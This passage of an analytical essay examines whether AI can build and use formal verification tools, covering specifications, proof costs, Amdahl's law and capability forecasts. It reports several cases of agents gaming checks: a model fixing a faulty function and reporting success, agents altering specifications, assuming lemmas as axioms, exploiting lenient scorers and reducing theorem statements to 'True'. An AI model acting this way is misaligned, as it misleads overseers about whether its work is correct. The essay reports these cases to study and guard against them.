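The word "smooth" in C serves the same purpose as the counting condition in the sorting example. Without it, someone could apply an infinitely strong force at one moment and cause a breakdown from which we'd learn nothing about fluids. Mathematicians had already produced breakdowns in related equations using forces that weren't smooth, and these didn't qualify for the prize.

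### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to protect society from dangerous AI by requiring proofs that machines and infrastructure are safe. One critic objects that such proofs are about models of these systems. The critic argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start, so even a perfect proof may not apply to the real system.

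Suppose a proof shows that a lift never moves with its doors open. The proof has to assume something about the sensor that detects open doors. If ice blocks the sensor, the theorem is still true of the model, but someone may fall down the shaft. An engineer could add ice to the model, but no theorem guarantees that nothing else is missing.

An advocate of provable safety replies that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary life, though not extreme settings such as black holes. Engineers also have good formal models of their own fields, with rules for safe design. Nobody needs to verify every possible system, because people can choose designs that are easy to verify, just as programmers can avoid programs too tangled to analyse.

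A sceptic answered the point about physics by saying that the fundamental laws are of little use to an engineer. Someone who knew only quantum theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not in practice work out how ice behaves under high pressure. Engineers rely on approximations fitted to experiments, and use different ones for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. A physicist defended the laws and argued that scientists usually know what each approximation leaves out, but he said that he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

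Another participant argued that it may be feasible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but far harder to prove that it harms nothing else. A program could send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach. The advocate proposed proving narrower properties instead, for instance that a device doesn't leak its cryptographic keys to a defined class of attackers.

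The critic is right that a proof can't show that its own model is accurate. This is true of computer hardware as well as biology. On some memory chips, reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. If a proof's model of the chip leaves out this effect, the program can still be open to attack even though the proof is valid.

But people have no way around this either. They find faults in models by testing them against the world, as the xv6 researchers did, and an agent with access to the hardware could run the same kind of test. In a thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Ammann (2026) proposes a programme that would use AI to expand mathematical modelling far beyond what is possible today, though this has not yet been achieved. Modelling still requires experiments, but it is not obvious that a person has to run them.

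### Finding bad specifications without asking anyone

An agent can find some faults in a specification without being told what the specification is for, by looking for an input that has no acceptable output. If the sorting specification required each number to be strictly smaller than the next, the input [2, 2] would have no acceptable output, because the output must contain both 2s.

It can also look for an input with two acceptable outputs. For the specification that requires only that the output be in order, a solver would quickly find that [] and [1] are both acceptable for the input [1]. This doesn't show whether the author meant to allow both outputs, and in some cases, such as the two Smiths, the author may not care.

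Attempts at a proof can expose conflicts too, as happened with the serial port in xv6.

Proving a program correct is a much less reliable test of its specification than comparing that specification with another. In the CLEVER audit, the correctness proofs revealed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification, often because the fault had made it easier to meet. When comparing two specifications, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 between them flagged the benchmark as faulty on 77 of the 81 problems where the audit had found a faulty specification or supporting definition, although the audit's verdicts had come from Claude's runs.

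Comparisons fail when both sides share a mistake. On one CLEVER problem, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the human one only because both used the same faulty definition, which Sosso and colleagues discovered by inspecting the work themselves. The benchmark's form of equivalence had a hole as well. It asks whether exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications:

```
for every program f:
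    f meets specification P  if and only if  f meets specification Q
```

If no program can meet either P or Q, this is true even when the two have nothing else in common. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a working program for each specification, which would rule out this case.

Specialists in formal methods warn more broadly that formal work can be as sloppy as any other code. They once asked an early Gemini model to test a deliberately faulty sorting function by running it on many inputs and checking a stated property. The model fixed the function, tested its own version and reported success. An agent can similarly simplify a program that is hard to verify and then prove the simpler version correct. It can also prove that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour, but assume that the program always finishes, which may be what is in doubt.

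This is a strong objection to treating a checked proof as a guarantee of quality, but a weaker argument that people are indispensable. A harness can lock the original program so that an agent can't quietly replace it, and a second agent can search for hidden assumptions. The specialists also see AI help with drawing out and checking specifications as one of the more promising directions. But a person or an AI still has to decide what the harness should lock, and that decision can be wrong.

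### Agents that choose a goal and write the test

The most direct test of the claim that a person must decide what to prove is to leave people out. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research system with a mode that does almost this. The operator writes a general goal in plain text and starts the job. The default goal asks for an open problem whose best known answer a program can check exactly. The rest runs without people:

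1. An agent searches public catalogues and picks an open problem. It writes a program, here called the scorer, that grades proposed solutions, and at least four test cases with known results.
2. A fixed control program, which the agents can't change, runs the scorer on those cases.
3. Another agent checks that the problem is still open and tries to construct invalid solutions that the scorer would accept. If it succeeds, the first agent has to repair the scorer.
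4. Further agents search for a better solution than the published record.
5. A fresh agent, which sees only the problem and the best solution, writes its own checker. The control program compares its result with the scorer's.
6. A final agent writes the report, including the limits of what the run established.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, and each run cost between $7.59 and $9.97. One run searched for a small sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any 31 numbers, and found one with 180 comparisons. The other two searched for large error-correcting codes. All three results tied the public record and were reported as ties. The auditing agent rejected one proposed task before any search began because the record it cited was out of date.

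In one run, however, the scorer favored worse solutions, and none of the checks caught it. The agent that writes the scorer also writes its test cases, so a misunderstanding can affect both. The final comparison checks whether two programs assign the same value to a solution, and they can agree even if the search was trying to make that value worse.

The project's best results also involved more human judgement. It improved on the published record for four open problems in quantum information, but the operator had chosen those problems and written the scorers. Elsewhere in the project, agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round.

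The three autonomous runs are still a counterexample to the absolute form of the third claim. An agent chose a precise goal, wrote the test for it and had other agents audit the test, and the results passed an independent check. This is a small-scale version of grade 5 for a very simple kind of verifier, though people had built the control program and the catalogues. Nobody has shown agents doing this for a large program whose users want many things at once.

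### Whose purposes the tools serve

The specification argument is weak when applied to an AI that builds the verification tools themselves. A kernel for a known logic and a solver both have short specifications. A program verifier also needs a semantics, which an agent can test against the real machine. Designing a new logic involves harder choices about what is useful, but an AI that does its own mathematics could judge that by what helps in its own work.

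An AI that proves things for its own purposes doesn't have to guess what someone else meant. It can still be wrong about its goal, as the reversed scorer shows, or about how the world behaves. These are ordinary errors that more tests and independent checks can reduce.

When people want to use the tools, they decide whether the specification is right. An AI may draft better specifications than they can and find cases they never considered, but some choices depend only on what they want. An agent that writes a sorting program for a school register can show the secretary two lists that order the Smiths differently and ask which is right. The secretary can answer in a few seconds, but the agent can't deduce the answer from the axioms of any logic.

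## Training data, computing cost and the human work that remains

An AI could build a good proof assistant and still do worse with it than with Lean, because language models have been trained on a great deal of Lean code and none in a newly invented language. A new system would also need computing power, regular repairs and, at least for now, people to direct and review the work.

### Does a new proof language need a corpus?

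Models can fail completely in a language that barely appears in their training data. FORM is a programming language that physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. According to *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with up to 756 billion parameters wrote no syntactically valid FORM programs on one set of tasks unless they were given the documentation. An AI that invents a proof language can also write its documentation, but it is still unclear whether it also needs a large collection of existing proofs to train on.

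Comparisons between proof languages don't show a simple effect of training data. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with matching specifications. Dafny and Verus send their proof conditions to an SMT solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write the proof. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

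Automation seems to have mattered more than the amount of training data. Lean has a far larger public library than Dafny or Verus, but models did not do best in it. That library is mostly mathematics, which may help little with algorithms. Zhao and colleagues found that models usually wrote valid Dafny and could concentrate on the logic, but they struggled with the syntax of Verus and sometimes made up tactics and lemmas in Lean.

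Later systems also improved on the low score in Lean. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a Lean system that reached 62.3% on the same 77 tasks. By October 2026, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had proved or refuted all 189 tasks in another Lean benchmark, using an existing model with no further training.

The most direct test used a language too new for the model to have studied. In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Minilang, a recent proof language for Isabelle. Minilang's corpus of about 340,000 proofs came out on 22 December 2025, four weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. Given three hours per problem, Opus 4.5 proved 72 of 73 competition problems in Minilang, and it proved the last one with more time.

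The model wrote the name and arguments of each proof step in JSON, a common data format, and the agent's software turned this into Minilang, so the model didn't have to learn Minilang's punctuation. The model could also hand small steps to automated provers.

Minilang's steps resemble ordinary mathematical reasoning, and Xu and colleagues warn that the approach may not work for languages that resemble it less. The problems also came from a well-known benchmark, so the model may have seen solutions in other languages. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use what it knows in a new notation, as Claude Code also did when it wrote a Lean kernel in Vow. It is weaker evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar logic.

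### How a checker can supply the missing data

Once an AI has a working checker, it can make its own corpus:

1. It writes a manual and finds a few short proofs by trial and error.
2. It generates many new statements, for example by varying known theorems.
3. For each statement, it searches for a proof and for a refutation.
4. It trains on the ones the checker accepts, then returns to the statements it could not settle.

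With the max function from the first section, one round might produce this:

```
max(a, b) = max(b, a)                    proved
max(a, b) = a                            refuted by a = 0, b = 1
max(a, max(b, c)) = max(max(a, b), c)    unsettled, try again later
```

The refuted statement is useful too, because a model that recognizes false lemmas wastes less effort on them.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* applies this method to software. Its data generator, AEGIS, writes Rust solutions to programming-contest problems and translates them into Lean. It then generates specifications, freezes each one, and labels it only after Lean's kernel has checked a proof or a refutation.

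An AI can also translate an existing library. CompCert is a C compiler that people wrote and verified in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and many agents translated its core to Lean in about six weeks. The original has 149,038 lines and the Lean version 391,963. A translation on this scale would give a new proof language a sizeable corpus from the start.

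However, a checker can't identify which theorems are worth learning. An AI could fill its corpus with millions of trivial facts about the max function without getting better at verifying a compiler. Translated libraries help because people have already selected their theorems for usefulness.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A simple program can find a proof of any statement that has one. It lists all possible texts, shortest first, and runs the proof checker on each. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in advance, for every statement, whether a proof exists.

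Some short statements have extremely long proofs, because no formula can calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a program searching for a proof could stop at that limit and report that none exists. The program could then decide whether any given statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

Undecidability therefore rules out a tool that settles every question, whether people or an AI built it. It still allows a tool to prove any particular theorem that has a proof, and a verifier can be very useful even if it sometimes fails to reach an answer.

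In practice the number of possible proofs is a bigger obstacle. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, so a prover has to guess well. The kernel can check a finished proof in one pass without guessing, although a single step can involve a long calculation.

### What large proofs cost

The proof of the xv6 operating system takes about 81 minutes to build and check on a 24-core machine, including 17 minutes to list the axioms behind the main theorem. The agents that wrote the proof ran for a total of 2,153 hours, including time waiting for Rocq. Checking can take longer for the largest proofs. In Andrew Sutherland's test of the Riemann library, Lean's official kernel was still running on the evening of the release.

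Checking takes more time during development than these figures suggest, because agents recheck their work after every change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worried about this throughout the xv6 project, since one slow proof delays everyone who rebuilds the project. They put the proof of each function in a separate file so that Rocq could check many at once. Some files still took several minutes, so they built a tool that keeps Rocq's state in memory. When an agent edits a proof, the tool reruns it only from the first changed command.

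Estimates of the cost of finding proofs vary widely. Xu and colleagues multiplied another agent's average of $12.60 per problem by the roughly 70,000 proof goals in seL4, which gives about $900,000. Their own agent, using GPT-5.5, spent $3.90 per solved goal on a set of program-verification problems. At that price, the seL4 goals would cost about $270,000.

Both figures are based on proving each goal separately. The xv6 agents could reuse lemmas and notes from neighbouring proofs, and their subscriptions cost less than $3,000. Subscriptions are much cheaper than paying per token, so that price understates the computing involved. The two operating systems also differ. Still, the cost of an isolated goal is probably a poor guide to the cost of a whole project.

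More proof attempts bring diminishing returns. The prover in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) proved 46.4% of 660 seL4 theorems with up to 64 attempts at each. Quadrupling the limit to 256 raised this to 51.7%.

### Repairing old proofs

A proof can stop working even if the program never changes. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-copying code that Ochem had verified seven years earlier in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. Newer versions of the prover search differently, and the latest could no longer complete the old proofs.

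Ochem expected the repair to take him several days. After he discussed the strategy with an agent, the agent finished it in about an hour, mostly spent running the prover. He then had the agent simplify the proofs so that the time limit for each check could drop from 600 seconds to 120. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools, so this is a vendor's account of one success, but others can inspect the changes, which are public.

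*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) gives a more sceptical account from outside AdaCore. Spiwack specified a small SAT solver in Rocq and left nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. The agent was good at updating the proofs after a change, partly because it would add a missing lemma in another file, which ordinary automation doesn't do. But it also altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms. Once, it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct.

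Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the code. The agent wrote the program and its proofs much faster than he would have, but he thinks he could have written the program without the proofs sooner by hand.

In the xv6 project, adapting the proofs to new kernel versions took only 1.8% of the agents' recorded time, and most changes were mechanical. The update that took the most work added a check to the C code, so the specification had to change too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing specifications was the slowest part of the whole project. A stronger specification can require edits in many files, and when they didn't know in advance exactly what it should contain, they discovered its faults one at a time, and each attempt took about an hour.

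### Amdahl's law

Even if proofs took almost no effort to produce, the rest of a project would still take time. Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and agents can do a fraction f of the work s times as fast. The remaining 1 − f takes as long as before.

```
new time  =  (1 − f) + f/s

speed-up  S  =  1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)
```

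If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, so it runs about 9 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the project would run only 10 times faster.

The table applies this to an imaginary project of 100 days. Merging here means fitting finished work into a shared system.

| Work | Days at first | Proofs 100 times faster | Review also twice as fast |
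|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specification | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Review | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Merging | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 10.9 | 8.9 |

After the first improvement, making proofs another ten times faster would save less than a day. Doubling the speed of review saves two.

Using an AI agent can also add human work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Mike Dodds of Galois used Claude Code in 2025 to formalize a paper he had co-written in 2009. The agent completed many steps by itself, but it occasionally misunderstood a concept in a way that Lean accepted, recorded the misunderstanding in comments, and later relied on those comments. Correcting these rare errors took so long that Dodds thought he would have been faster by hand. More than 60% of the Lean code was definitions, which someone would have to audit.

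### Can agents do the remaining work?

Amdahl's law doesn't imply that people must keep doing the review, specification and merging. In the CompCert port, agents did most of the review. The translating agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove, and their builds gave no warning. Other agents compared the statements with the Rocq originals and found the problem before large-scale work on the proofs began.

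Review and repair used 59% of the project's 83.5 billion recorded tokens, while the main stage of proof-writing used about a quarter. Some of this review was probably unnecessary. Wang and colleagues completed 11 broad rounds, but the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third.

Agents also merged the changes. Each worked on its own files, and the system accepted a change only if it built correctly with the other agents' latest work. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 organized the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical points, and only three proposed a technical solution or direction. These counts show that the agents needed little help with the mathematics, but they don't measure how long the expert spent reading and thinking.

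A new specification would be harder to review, because reviewers would have no original to compare it with. Contributions to a shared library such as Mathlib also take longer to merge when human maintainers have to approve them.

Even without people in the process, Amdahl's law would limit how much a faster model could speed up the work. Suppose an agent spends half its time running its model and half waiting for the checker. If the model became instantaneous, the agent would work only twice as fast. Ochem's agent spent more than half its time waiting, so a faster prover would have helped it more than a faster model.

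### Why an AI would keep using Lean

None of the projects described so far has produced a complete AI-built replacement for Lean. This is weak evidence that AI can't build one, because an AI that can already use Lean has little to gain from replacing it. Building a new tool pays only if:

```
number of uses × saving per use  >  cost of building + cost of switching
```

A new proof assistant would start at a large disadvantage, without Mathlib, a collection of independent kernels or users who trust its results. The benefit may be small, since Lean can already express and check most of what the AI needs to prove. Human teams weigh the same tradeoff. The seL4 team extended Isabelle instead of replacing it, and nobody takes that as evidence that they couldn't have written a proof assistant.

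In the CompCert port, agents worked around a gap in an existing tool. CompCert uses an infinite sequence of events to describe some programs that run forever, and Lean 4.33 has no built-in way to define that kind of data. The agents instead represented the sequence as a function that gives the event at each position, and proved that this version supported the arguments the compiler's proof needed. This took far less work than designing a logic with infinite sequences built in.

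The lack of a replacement doesn't show that an AI could build one, either. A better test would be to give agents a large budget, ask them for a complete proof assistant and see which parts they fail to build.

### When building would pay

A new tool is worth building when it removes a short delay that occurs very often. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, a model designed a better interface between agents and Rocq. The simplest interface recompiles the whole file on each call, which takes 266 milliseconds. The new one keeps a session open and takes about one millisecond, which would save about 74 hours over a million calls. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76% of a set of test problems, compared with 72% using an established interface and 43% using only the compiler.

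Moving to a different tool can also be worth the effort. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each of the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert and asked it to make the compiled programs run faster while keeping the correctness proof. In Lean, it produced 106 variants that passed a full build, and the best made 29 test programs 11.7% faster than the original compiler did. In Rocq, it produced 40, and the best gained 2.3%. The Lean compiler takes about twice as long to run, and a single trial in each language can't rule out luck. But a project that expects many such improvements could justify a six-week port.

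Cheaper porting also weakens the case for staying with Lean. If someone built a much better proof assistant, agents could probably move large parts of Mathlib to it, though the ports so far have been into a language already in the models' training data.

Building a new tool is easier to justify when no suitable one exists, as may happen with a new processor or programming language. An AI might also have to build its own if it had no access to Lean. If the only worry is a bug in Lean's kernel, the AI can write another kernel for the same logic and keep using Mathlib.

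## What building and using tools imply for capability forecasts

When an AI uses Lean, its benchmark scores reflect both the model and its tools, including the checker, the library, the harness and any software that divides up the work. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved 43% of one set of test problems with only the compiler and 76% with a better interface.

Forecasters run into trouble when they carry such a figure over to a new setting, where the tools may be better, worse or missing.

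### Building a tool and using one

An agent can build a strong tool and still be bad at using another one. LLM2SMT, the SMT solver that an agent wrote in early 2026, solved only 32 fewer problems than z3, but Lean accepted just 285 of its proofs. Janota and Olšák write that producing full proofs "appears to be beyond the capabilities of the LLM".

The low score was partly due to Lean, which ran out of time, stack space or its internal allowance of steps in 1,640 attempts. But the agent also couldn't reliably tell which steps of the solver's reasoning had to appear in the proof.

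Skill at using tools doesn't guarantee skill at building them. The agents in the xv6 project wrote more than a million lines of Rocq but were poor at introducing abstractions, which is essential to designing a program logic. The Riemann proof required no new tool, so it is little evidence about whether Claude could have built Lean.

The two abilities are probably still somewhat correlated, since an agent that understands a logic well has an advantage in both. A forecaster can treat one as weak evidence of the other.

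### Three forecasting errors

Forecasters can mistakenly credit the model with work that a tool did. Someone who knows only that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days might expect the same pace in a field without a library like Mathlib or a platform like Prove2Me, which DAPLab says made the proof possible.

The translation of a Rocq textbook into Lean gives a rough idea of how large such an effect can be. *lf-lean*, by Theorem, the verification company that ran the project, estimates that models would have succeeded less than 20% of the time if they had to translate and verify each statement along with all its dependencies. They never succeeded with more than nine dependencies at once. When the researchers supplied the dependencies already translated and verified, the agents completed 97% of the statements without further help.

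Another error is to treat a missing tool as a lasting barrier. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names missing tools as one of three obstacles to wider verification. It says, for example, that researchers lack adequate frameworks for concurrent systems, and notes that the multi-core version of seL4 is still unverified. But the xv6 proof covers a multi-core kernel. Two researchers designed the logic it needed and agents wrote it out, all within 102 days.

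Agents have since taken on more of this work. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* described a proof about the compiled library that the messaging app Signal uses. Gemini agents wrote the Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its registers and memory, and the behaviour of Linux processes. They then wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the program's instructions to those definitions. People set the scope, wrote instructions for the agents and reviewed the 1% of the codebase that an agent had flagged. The processor was a very thoroughly documented Arm design, so this doesn't show that agents could do the same for an obscure machine.

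The third error is to infer from an AI's skill with inherited tools that it could do without them. During a long proof, Lean repeatedly catches the model's mistakes. An AI that has to write its own checker loses that help in the work where an undetected mistake matters most. Even agents working under strict rules inherit a lot. Janota and Jakubův did not allow the agents that wrote the solver primo to read other SMT solvers' code, but let them see a reference solver's running times and statistics. An agent can learn from those figures what speed is achievable, which the people who wrote the first solvers had to find out for themselves.

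### A worked illustration

Suppose someone wants to forecast whether an AI will verify a bank's old COBOL program by a certain date. COBOL is a business language from 1959 with many incompatible dialects, each of which needs its own semantics. Researchers tried to write one in the 1990s, but by their own account it applied to only 40% of COBOL. People may well not supply the necessary tools in time. The forecast depends on three probabilities:

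- q is the chance that people supply the tools in time.
- b is the chance that the AI can build them in time if people don't.
- p is the chance that the AI succeeds once it has the tools.

The overall chance of success, P, is then:

```
P  =  qp + (1 − q)bp
```

With the invented values q = 0.3 and p = 0.8, this gives:

```
people supply the tools:     0.3 × 0.8      =  0.24
the AI has to build them:    0.7 × b × 0.8  =  0.56b

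P  =  0.24 + 0.56b
```

| b | P |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

Suppose the true value of b is 0.5, so that P is 0.52. A forecaster who has seen the AI succeed 80% of the time in a well-equipped field, and attributes none of that success to the tools, will predict 0.80. One who assumes that only people can build tools will set b to 0 and predict 0.24. One who assumes that the AI is as good at building verifiers as it is at proofs will set b to 0.8 and predict 0.69.

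The value of b matters less when people are likely to supply the tools anyway. If q were 0.9, raising b from 0 to 0.5 would raise P only from 0.72 to 0.76. An AI's ability to build verifiers therefore has little effect on forecasts for popular languages, but a large effect on forecasts for languages that few specialists want to work on.

The formula assumes that the AI does equally well with its own tools and with tools people built. If its chance of success with its own tools were only 0.4, P at b = 0.5 would fall from 0.52 to 0.38. People may also have left a tool unbuilt because it is unusually hard to build, in which case an AI's record on easier tools would make b look too high. Forecasters also have to decide how to count a tool like the xv6 logic, which people designed and agents wrote.

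### How some forecasts have fared

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification vastly cheaper and bring it into mainstream software engineering. He started from the effort of verifying seL4, which he put at half a person-day per line of code, and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. He could imagine AI fully automating the process "in the next few years".

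He looks right about cost. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report from October 2026, describes a joint project by Anthropic and Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs, and turned them into specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs, which Rocq checked, came to about 180 million lines, more than people could have written by hand. One of the bugs they revealed, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

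There is much less evidence that verification has become mainstream. The guarantees cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment, while most people run these libraries on other processors. Metz's *Cyber Defence* names Anthropic, OpenAI and three startups (&Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence) that hope to verify the world's software with AI. These companies specialize in AI or verification, whereas Kleppmann's forecast was about ordinary software engineers.

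Kleppmann suspected that culture would soon be the limiting factor, and experience with earlier verified software supports this view. miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, took ten years to develop but has had little use, partly because other software would need rewriting to work with it. Firefox's adoption of a verified cryptography library was difficult because the generated code didn't follow the usual style. AI can help with both problems, but it can't make a cautious organization replace software that already works.

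Lean's official kernel has not been formally verified, and in the summer of 2026 people got it to accept several invalid proofs. This weakens one of his supporting arguments, that the proof checker is itself verified and so it is "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past it.

Kevin Buzzard's Fermat project is a more dramatic case. He had a five-year grant, and according to Anthropic, the plan for the initial phase alone runs to 86 pages. On 8 April 2026, four months before the agents began, Buzzard (2026) described his plans for the year in a talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, and how automatic formalization "might help further along the line". Leonardo de Moura recalls in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, that Buzzard laughed that April when someone asked whether AI would help. Both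 accounts may be true, but the talk shows that Buzzard took the possibility seriously and expected it to matter later.

Five years was a sensible estimate for people working with 2024 tools, and the eleven-day figure leaves out the years of human work the agents built on. Even so, the forecast was badly wrong about when a finished proof would exist, and someone who had seen only the agents' failed early attempts could easily have made the same mistake.

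*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives a more cautious forecast with an explicit model. It assumes that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's size, and takes seL4 as its reference, at 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. If AI speeds up the work by a factor s, then:

```
person-years  =  20 × (lines / 10,000)² / s
```

Under this model, a hundredfold speed-up lets the same team verify a program only ten times as long. Linux has about 40 million lines, so verifying it would take 3.2 million person-years even with that speed-up. The essay's forecast is a speed-up of 3 to 10 times over the next few years, and its advice for most projects is to stay well below 500,000 lines.

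The xv6 proof suggests that this range was too low for some projects. For a kernel of 6,657 lines, the formula gives about 8.9 person-years (106 person-months) without AI. The two researchers needed at most seven person-months, so the speed-up was about 15-fold, though the comparison is rough.

The assumption that effort grows quadratically may also be too pessimistic, and the essay concedes that it rests on limited data. Theorem argues that if a program consists of parts with clear interfaces, people or agents can verify each part separately, so the effort grows more nearly in proportion to the program's length. Verifying Linux would still be an enormous job. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a current attempt to verify the part of Linux that sets up connections in the encryption system WireGuard, which is about 1,200 lines, or 0.003% of the whole.

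Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has been more confident. He gave each of three predictions for the end of 2027 a probability above 80%, with a caveat about specifications. The deadline is still a year away. If each prediction had exactly an 80% chance and they were independent, all three would come true about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so a single failure would be weak evidence that he was overconfident.

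The research institute RAND surveyed experts in 2026 about a narrower subject, verified infrastructure for machine learning. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) says the study examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the systems on which AI runs. A project called Keystone has recently begun to build part of such a system. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says the project covers the software that runs language models for many customers at once, where a fault could expose one customer's queries to another on the same graphics processor. The British agency ARIA funds Keystone under a call for proposals whose premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". ARIA's funding is good evidence that funders expect AI-assisted verification to work on production software, but Keystone is too new to show whether they are right.

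### What the lf-lean chart leaves out

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In February 2026, Theorem added a curve for verified software to METR's chart. It rises faster than METR's curve for ordinary programming, and Theorem concludes that verified software engineering "appears to be catching up".

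The new curve is based on four points: three older benchmarks (AlphaVerus, FVAPPS and Verina) and lf-lean. For the three older benchmarks alone, Theorem used METR's growth rate and estimated only the curve's height. The faster growth therefore appears only when Theorem adds its own result, lf-lean.

The points also measure something different from METR's horizons, which mark the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Theorem timed people on the hardest problems that AI had solved in each project, so one lucky success can raise a point considerably.

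The chart counts only the time a person would need to write the program, not the time to prove it correct. For lf-lean, Theorem estimates that people would have needed three months for the translation and another two and a half person-years for the proofs. Theorem left out proof time on purpose to compare how much working software each method delivers. That is reasonable for this comparison, but it means the chart can't show how long a proof an AI can manage.

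It also doesn't show how much people had prepared. They built a program called rocq-dove, which generates the statement that each translation must satisfy and grades the result. Much of the difficulty was in defining a correct translation. Under the simplest definition, any two true statements match, so "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. If the textbook leaves a definition open, rocq-dove stops an agent from filling it in with a contradictory one, such as an empty set of real numbers, which would let the agent prove anything.

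The agents also used a tool they had not built, Gaëtan Gilbert's rocq-lean-import, which brings Lean definitions into Rocq so that a proof can compare the two versions. The agents ran on several frontier models, and the researchers gave hard statements more attempts and different setups. People then spent about 15 hours on six statements that no model could handle. Another 33 statements depended on those six, and the agents finished them afterwards.

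Theorem's headline 350-fold speed-up compares those 15 hours with an estimated 2.75 person-years of manual work. Nobody timed a human team on the whole job. The 15 hours also exclude the work of building rocq-dove and the harness. Leaving this work out is fair if people use the tools for many other translations, as Theorem intends, but the saving on a single project is smaller. A forecaster who reads the chart as a measure of models alone would credit them with all this preparation.

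### Drexler's view of automated software

Eric Drexler avoids that mistake because he doesn't measure progress by individual models. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, written when Claude Sonnet 3.5 was new, he expects ordinary software to coordinate many specialized models. A general model would find out what people want and pass instructions to the specialized models, which would write, test and criticize code.

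Formal methods would make the results trustworthy. Drexler compares learning to write verified code to learning the game of Go, but when writing code, the system can take back any move, so a bad choice only makes the search longer.

He divides the problem of specifications by how much they require from people:

- Nearly everyone wants some properties, such as software that doesn't crash or let intruders in. People need to do almost nothing.
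- When AI replaces existing software, the old behaviour largely shows what the new version should do. The human part may be small and informal.
- New functions require people to explore options and choose, with AI explaining the consequences.

The 2026 projects fit this division well. The proofs about 123 libraries concern crashes, and the fuzz tests already contained most of what the specifications needed. The textbook and CompCert translations had originals to match. Progress is harder to find on new functions, where people have to decide what the code should do.

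Drexler underestimated AI in one respect. He notes that people using formal methods develop code and proof together and don't try to prove theorems about arbitrary code. But xv6, the Signal library and the open-source libraries all existed before anyone used AI to verify them, and the proofs are about their compiled machine code.

His argument about trust is less convincing. He says nobody needs to trust the AI because proof checkers are small and simple. But small checkers still had soundness bugs in 2026, and he assumes that someone other than the AI supplies the checker. He deliberately leaves out timelines, so his essay can't be wrong about timing, but it also doesn't help estimate b.

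### A test that would separate building from using

None of the projects described so far measures b directly, because the AI in each could rely on a human-built checker, solver or reference program. A direct test would give the AI a job for which no tool exists. After a model's training has ended, organizers could invent a small processor and a programming language for it, and supply an English manual and a working emulator. They would also prepare 100 secret programs, each with a claim about what it does. Half the claims would be false because of a subtle fault in the program.

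To keep the two abilities apart, the organizers would run three trials:

| Trial | Who builds the verifier | Who proves the claims | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Human experts | The model | Skill with good tools |
| Building | The model | A fixed agent, the same for every entrant | Quality of the tools |
| Both | The model | The model | Success without supplied tools |

A model that makes good tools but uses them badly would still score well in the building trial. LLM2SMT's agent might have been such a model.

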